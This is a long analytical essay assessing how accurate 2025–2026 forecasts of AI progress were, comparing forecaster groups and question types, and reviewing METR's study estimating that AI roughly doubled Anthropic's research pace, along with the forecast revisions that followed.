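How accurate company leaders were depends heavily on which leaders one counts. Hassabis's date for a Millennium problem was only about two months too early. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee such progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus has been more accurate about Musk. Musk missed the end-of-2025 date he gave in April 2024 and now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman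 level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says that Musk simply moved the date back. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on each prediction and got no reply.

The two predictions differ slightly, but treating them as one lets us test Todd's rule. Musk's original wait was about 20 months, and the new date makes it 44, or 2.2 times as long. That is within the threefold delay Todd allows, but few people would call a two-year delay "only a little" too optimistic. The rule is so lenient that Musk's 2024 prediction would not count as wrong until April 2029.

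### Forecasts that had not come due

The table of Todd's forecasts covers five measures, and only the end-of-2025 forecast for work tasks had come due when he wrote. AI could already have exceeded the other forecasts, but nobody could judge any of them too high before its deadline.

Todd's revenue forecast is the clearest example. He acknowledged that his median of $225 billion might be too high. The autumn figures for OpenAI and Anthropic total about $131 billion, which would have to grow by more than 70% by the end of December to reach his median without revenue from other companies. His forecast will probably count as an overprediction, but it wasn't one in October. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion had been too low since the summer.

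The accuracy of AI 2027 also depends on the measure. Todd rates it among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, the range given in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). But AI 2027 underpredicted revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

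The missing deadlines weaken Todd's claim that almost everyone was too slow, but the underpredictions he found still stand. A forecast that AI would reach a benchmark score in 2030 was wrong by years if AI reached it in 2026, whatever happens to the other questions. Even forecasters who expected fast progress were surprised. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in April that agentic coding had progressed faster over the previous three to five months than they had expected, although their 2025 scenario had been too fast. In November, Lifland and colleagues called METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "very unexpected". Both surprises were about software work, much of it measured by METR, so they are evidence of continued underprediction only in that area.

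## Does the direction of the error depend on the question, the forecaster or the date?

Of the 24 clear misses in the combined table, 16 forecasts were too low and 8 were too high. The kind of question distinguishes the low forecasts from the high ones better than the forecaster or the date does, but the three factors overlap too much in the record to separate their effects fully.

### Misses by kind of question

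| Kind of question | Too low | Too high | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, contests and mathematics problems | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| People's work with AI tools | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Broad claims and scenarios (Musk's date, AI 2027) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Public opinion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Company revenue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's risk ratings | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Forecasts about tests were too low seven times as often as they were too high, while forecasts about everything else were too high three times as often as they were too low. If the kind of question didn't matter, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 200 times. But that calculation treats the 24 cases as independent and fairly chosen, and they are neither. The pattern almost disappears in the sets that were scored in full, where test forecasts were too low twice and too high once, and the others were too low twice and too high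 twice.

Prieto's 69 questions are better evidence because the funder commissioned them as a set. In his analysis for Open Philanthropy (2023), the gap between benchmarks and each of the other categories was larger than chance would explain, though this was least certain for economic indicators. When an outcome fell below the crowd's median forecast, it usually fell below the 10th percentile too.

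The direction of the error can vary even among tests. Steinhardt's first contest included one benchmark of robustness, the ability to cope with images altered to cause errors, and forecasters slightly overestimated progress on it. A wiki page, *Jacob Steinhardt*, quotes his conclusion that safety properties may be behind schedule while capabilities advance quickly. A single result within the forecasters' 90% range is weak evidence for that.

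No row in the combined table concerns physical deployment. Outside the table, the XPT participants greatly overpredicted hydrogen and carbon capture, and Musk overpredicted robotaxis and humanoid robots. Driverless cars will provide a larger test by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected them to provide 20% of American rideshare trips by then, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Their share would have to double about once a year for six years to reach that level, and about every 13 months to reach the public's forecast of 12%.

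Automatic scoring can't fully explain why test forecasts tend to be too low, because revenue and opinion polls also produce plain numbers. A more likely explanation is how many people have to act and how quickly they can. A customer can subscribe in minutes, but a robotaxi service needs vehicles, permits and depots in each city. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters also have less good data to extrapolate when they predict AI's effects on the world. That would explain larger errors on such questions, but not why forecasters tend to expect too much.

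### Why claims with many conditions arrive late

Some forecasts come true only if several things happen together. Suppose a claim has five conditions, each 80% likely by the deadline and independent of the others. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Someone who judges each part likely may feel that the whole is likely too, when it has only a one-in-three chance. The effect on dates is just as large. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each with a median wait of five years and a constant yearly chance of arriving. The chance that all five have arrived after five years is only 3%, and the median wait for all five is almost 15 years.

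Independence is an extreme assumption, since one better model could satisfy several conditions at once. If there is a 70% chance of a general advance, and each condition is 95% likely with it and 45% likely without it, each condition still has an 80% chance overall. But the chance that all five hold rises to about 55%. If the conditions always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 80%.

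Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often have many conditions. For its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute required a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that falls short in one occupation fails the test. If there were 100 occupations and a system had an independent 99% chance of qualifying in each, it would have a 37% chance of qualifying in all of them. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, put the date at 2050.

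The same arithmetic applies to whole jobs. An agent that completes each of five necessary steps 80% of the time and can't recover from a failure finishes the job about a third of the time. This may partly explain why, in Naam's data, agents lagged so far behind their benchmark time horizons on companies' real work.

Benchmark records have the opposite structure, because only one system has to succeed. If five companies each have an independent 20% chance of passing a threshold this year, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Forecasters can account for either structure, but those who judge a record by a typical company's chances will underpredict it, and those who judge a joint claim by the chances of a typical condition will overpredict it.

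### Do models impress early and become useful late?

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) is the source of the saying that models become impressive on the optimists' schedule but useful on the sceptics'. He pointed out that companies train models skill by skill, and that a supply chain of firms builds practice environments for tasks such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were close to learning as people do. In June, after more than 100 hours of building tools for his podcast, Patel (2025) had already rated models 5 out of 10 on simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips.

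The AI Digest survey gives little support to the part about impressive models. If it were right, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 should have predicted benchmark scores better than the rest, but they did slightly worse. Epoch AI notes that people can expect a long wait for human-level machines without expecting slow benchmark progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects advanced AI to take decades. He differs from Lifland largely over how well benchmark scores reflect real ability.

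Revenue was almost twice the AI Digest forecast, which is the main evidence against the claim about usefulness. The share of work tasks done with AI also beat the forecast that Todd cites. By these measures, people adopted AI faster than many optimists expected.

But adoption doesn't measure how much more work gets done. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and companies may buy subscriptions because they have a similar impression. Sales can also be concentrated in a few uses. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi thought it premature to call 2025 the year of the agent, except perhaps in coding, where he found the label defensible. He attributed agents' shortcomings outside coding more to limited context and trouble with details of computer use than to a lack of intelligence. And $30.4 billion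 is only about 0.1% of American GDP, so revenue could exceed every forecast without visibly affecting growth.

The evidence therefore supports Patel's claim better for measured output than for use. Results in the trials of developers and laboratory beginners fell well short of forecasts, while spending and use exceeded them.

### Were forecasts of AI's impact too fast?

The commentator Richard Hanania makes a broader version of the argument. He separates the prediction that AI would improve very quickly, which he considers clearly correct, from the prediction that it would transform the world. Because he thinks the first came true, he finds the absence of economic growth and job losses more puzzling, and he asks how much longer everyone has to wait.

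One reply is that new technology always takes time to transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity.

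This reply supports the idea that AI will eventually matter, but not the expectation of a transformation this decade. If AI followed the same schedule from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the gains would appear between about 2042 and 2062. Anyone who expects faster change needs a reason why AI is different, and Sarma and colleagues give two. Software spreads almost at once, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users in two months, and very capable systems might help organisations adapt to them. The evidence so far is mixed. A study of Danish workers found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024, but that period was before reasoning models.

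A second reply is that many forecasts of AI's impact haven't reached their deadlines. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years, so his forecast runs until 2030. In January 2025, Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Low unemployment in 2026 can't refute either forecast, but an open deadline isn't evidence for them.

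Most experts did not predict a sudden transformation. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. That is a noticeable slowdown, but far from mass unemployment. Hanania's contrast therefore fits some company leaders and the AI 2027 scenario better than it fits forecasters in general.

### Does it matter who makes the forecast?

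Forecaster groups can be compared fairly only when they answer the same questions, so the next table compares superforecasters and specialists on questions that both groups answered. The first four rows come from XPT results published by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the last comes from the laboratory trial.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
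| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance | Yes | Specialists |
| MMLU score | 7.2% chance of the result | 25.0% chance of the result | 86.4% or higher | Specialists |
| Hydrogen, cost per kg in 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 | Superforecasters |
| CO₂ captured from air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 | Superforecasters |
| Beginners who succeed in the laboratory with AI | 16% | 40% (virologists) | 5.2% | Superforecasters |

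Specialists gave higher forecasts in every row, so they were more accurate when the outcome was high and less accurate when it was low. The laboratory trial therefore fits the same pattern as the XPT's climate questions. Five questions is a small sample, but it gives no reason to prefer one group's forecasts on every kind of question.

Some of the gap on AI arose because forecasters missed recent results. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the superforecasters' first-round forecast for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt attributes this to their not having accounted for Minerva. Their final forecasts were much higher. Hadshar says there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy on politics and economics carries over to technical questions, though they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists.

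Selection can also push a group's forecasts down. A participant in both the XPT and Hypermind's contest commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Others disagreed about whether forecasting markets should welcome such knowledge or whether using it would betray the company that shared it. If the best-informed people stay out, a group's forecast will be too low when a company is about to release a much better model.

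Steinhardt thought incentives and effort also mattered, because AI experts who gave formal forecasts for small rewards did better than he had expected from informal conversations. He suspected that people who choose to register forecasts are more likely to be right, too. Volunteers may take less care. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum by Epoch AI's calculation, probably because they hadn't checked the limit.

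The kind of expert seems to matter little. LEAP compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and only 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant, against about 20 expected by chance. The public differed more from the experts, expecting less progress in 71% of comparisons. People within a group can also disagree widely, as the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters did on LiveCodeBench Pro.

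AI Digest respondents and Metaculus users, two groups that follow AI, both forecast FrontierMath results and revenue for the end of 2025. Both groups came within two points of the FrontierMath result but were far too low on revenue, which suggests that the error depended more on the question than on who was forecasting. However, only three people contributed to the Metaculus revenue forecast.

Company leaders are the hardest group to compare, because they mostly make broad claims without probabilities. They have similar incentives to promise fast progress, but their dates differ by years. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. Todd found that the people who expected too much were mostly leaders. But the two forecasts by leaders in the combined table, Musk's on intelligence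 and Amodei's on code, weren't about test scores. When Hassabis predicted a specific mathematical result, he missed the date by only about two months.

### Did forecasts improve after reasoning models appeared?

If forecasters had learned from o1 and o3, the reasoning models of late 2024, later forecasts should have been too low less often.

| Date of forecast | Tests, contests and mathematics problems | Everything else |
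|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2024 | 6 too low, 1 too high | 0 too low, 1 too high |
| Winter 2024–25 onwards | 8 too low, 1 too high | 2 too low, 5 too high |

The share of misses that were too low fell from 75% to 63%, but only because the later forecasts covered more than tests. For tests alone, the share hardly changed, at six of seven before and eight of nine after, so the overall drop reflects a change in the questions rather than in the forecasters.

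The AI Digest survey shows more clearly how news affects forecasts. Its FrontierMath forecasts went from far too low to slightly too high when o3 appeared. Different people answered before and after, which could explain some of the change, but a single result seems to have reversed the direction of the error within weeks. The date of a forecast therefore matters, although the correction may not last once the news is old. The LEAP experts who answered in late 2025 knew about reasoning models and still underpredicted LiveCodeBench Pro.

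Forecast errors should grow with lead time when the quantity being forecast grows exponentially. If a quantity triples each year and a forecaster expects it to double, the result will be 1.5 times the forecast after one year and 7.6 times after five. But Prieto found in his Open Philanthropy analysis that accuracy was about the same on questions that resolved within a year of closing and on those that took about two years. He measured accuracy rather than the direction of errors, and only over short lead times. Some of the most striking misses also came on very short-term forecasts. Manifold traders gave a 6% chance to an ARC-AGI-2 score that was reached within about two months.

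The effect of longer lead times can't be tested yet, because a forecast for 2030 or later can't be shown to be too high until its date arrives.

### A comparison that would separate the three

In the combined table, the question, the forecaster and the date rarely vary independently. Seven of the eight forecasts made by December 2024 were about tests. Tournament questions were mostly about benchmarks, while company leaders mostly talked about general intelligence, so the claim that experts predict milestones too late and executives too early may only reflect the different things they were forecasting.

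To separate the explanations, organisers would have to put the same questions to superforecasters, domain experts, volunteers and company leaders on the same day. They would also have to pair each question about a test with one about real-world use. For instance, they could pair a coding benchmark score with the time developers save in a controlled trial, and a robotics test score with the number of robots at work. Half the questions of each kind would come due after one year and half after three. Everyone would give full probability distributions, and the organisers would score every question at its deadline, including those on which nothing happened.

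If the question determines the direction, all groups should forecast too low on the test and too high on its partner. If the forecaster does, one group should give higher forecasts than the others on both. Repeating the exercise each year with new questions would show whether the errors shrink. Detecting even a fairly strong bias takes nearly 40 independent questions, so covering tests, whole jobs, physical deployment, public opinion and joint claims would take about 200.

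Several surveys already cover more than one type of question or group of forecasters. LEAP puts the same questions about AI research, robotics and the economy to experts, superforecasters and the public. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest asked their 2026 respondents about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) covers 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Once its questions come due, comparing the forecasts with the outcomes can show which groups expected too much economic change. The main gap is company leaders, whose public statements can't be put on the same scale if they lack a probability or a deadline.

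## How did forecasters revise their views after these errors?

In 2025 and 2026, many forecasters changed their predicted dates for advanced AI, but not all in the same direction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, earlier in April 2026 and much earlier in November 2026. It published reasons for each change, so its record is the best for checking whether forecasters corrected their errors or overcorrected.

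### What a change of forecast can show

A forecaster who uses evidence well cannot predict the direction of their own next revision. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance but expects to say 60% next year already has a reason to say 60% today. Over many questions, a good forecaster's upward and downward revisions should therefore cancel out. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the forecaster corrects too little each time, while large swings back and forth suggest overreaction to weak evidence. Neither pattern proves much in a short series, since three revisions will all go the same way by chance one time in four.

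Median dates also drift later without any new evidence. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening each year until it happens, and the median wait is five years. If a year passes without the event, the median wait is still five years, so the median date moves a year later. A move to a later date is therefore weaker evidence that a forecaster has changed their mind than an equal move to an earlier one.

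### The AI Futures Project's dates

The project forecasts several milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A third is an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks.

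| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland | Beats top experts | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | Beats top experts | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
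| November 2026 | Both | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Lifland's date moved two years later within four months in 2025. He attributed the change to early results from a new model of AI progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced that model in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind AI 2027 had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Evidence at the time, such as METR's trial of AI coding tools, supported this lower estimate.

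News coverage made the shift look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's median. Forecasts of AI dates usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the median later than the most likely year, so the two figures can be years apart in the same forecast.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again. METR had published its larger task set, and new models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement accounts for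 a little over six months of his 18-month move, or about a third. Cotra withdrew her January forecast of time horizons that spring because of the same model, so the two revisions are not independent.

In the August update, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier and added two ways of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They added these because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, an automated coder needs. The extra evidence made them somewhat more confident, but less than three months later they found that even their fastest forecast had been too slow.

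In 2025 the project moved its forecast to a later date, then moved it earlier three times. The full series looks like noise around a stable view, but the 2026 revisions alone look like those of a group still catching up. Several revisions came from new methods rather than new events, so the series is hard to read as a record of reactions to AI progress.

Other forecasters who followed the field closely had also thought progress in 2025 might be faster than it was. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that AI agents might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that. He calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was faster than before but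 not by much.

### Metaculus and the expert panel

Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus users moved to a later median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass several different tests. The move is poor evidence that they had become more sceptical about AI. The passage of time alone could account for a shift of up to 11 months. The question also requires one system to meet every condition, and milestones with many conditions tend to arrive late.

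LEAP avoided this drift by asking about AI's impact instead of its arrival date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026. They estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

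| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. These changes are small for a year in which AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. If large moves up and down were equally likely, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in favour of higher answers about one time in nine.

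Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which brought the two groups close together. Superforecasters had been less accurate than experts on the XPT's AI benchmarks, so their larger revision was in the right direction. Whether it was large enough depends on what happens by 2040.

Epoch AI argued that forecasters as a whole should not update much from the 2025 errors it found in the AI Digest survey, although individuals might have reason to. METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 led to much larger revisions.

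### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

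The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen before and since October 2025. For its main estimate only, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The last column applies that share to every estimate.

| Estimate | Pace relative to before | AI's effect alone, at an 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
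| Lowest, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest, with other choices of analysis | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate | 1.7 | 1.6 |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the 1.4 figure, which weakens the case for a doubling. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's early scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make 1.4 too low.

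Anthropic's own estimate of 1.7 appeared in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Forecasters who relied on public scores could not have seen them, so they had less reason to expect an acceleration.

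METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It treated the staff polls on productivity as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The estimate could be too low or too high. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists reasons why it might be too low, including the chance that further automation will speed up progress again. The estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks that a computer can check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

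### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it to redact most of the key evidence. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public would have to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. His argument is coherent, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors, as he partly conceded by calling the information commercially sensitive.

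An earlier disclosure shows why outsiders wanted the evidence itself. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. This was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures.

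The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Critics also questioned METR's independence, since it can study Anthropic only with the company's cooperation. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw from the work.

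### Forecasters who shortened their dates

Five days after the study came out, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI that could do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

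They checked the new date with several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
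| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree closely, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in those sources would shift their dates together. The project's own model also gives a later date if it must match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, because progress then accelerates more slowly.

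The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's study surprised others, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He argued that people who sharply changed their forecast dates had failed to update earlier. That fits a pattern of correcting too little each time, but they had a fair reason to wait, because the earlier figures came from a company with an interest in the answer, while METR could check the data itself.

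In a later post, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were now overreacting. Paul Christiano, who had made the Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky, went furthest. According to Mother Jones, he saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine called his view an outlier and said the most alarmed people belong to a small circle who know one another well. Their revisions are therefore not fully independent.

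### Forecasters who found the evidence thin

OpenAI published its own, more detailed data two weeks after METR's study, and its result was more modest. On an index similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found that its models' progress had sped up only slightly, Mother Jones reports. Both findings can be right if AI has helped one company more than the other, or if Anthropic was partly catching up.

Naam favours the second explanation. He thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from Anthropic catching up with its leading rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in spending on staff, data or experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much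 of the gain came from AI.

The AI Futures Project may have overcorrected, depending on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. If AI was speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7, the project's 2025 correction went too far, because the project had lowered the assumption that METR's study supports. If the true figure is nearer 1.3, as the comparison with all developers suggests, the 2025 correction was reasonable and the move in November went too far. The lower figure would also mean that Greenblatt was about right, since he had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to thezvi. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, but without the redacted evidence outsiders would still have to take much of it on trust.
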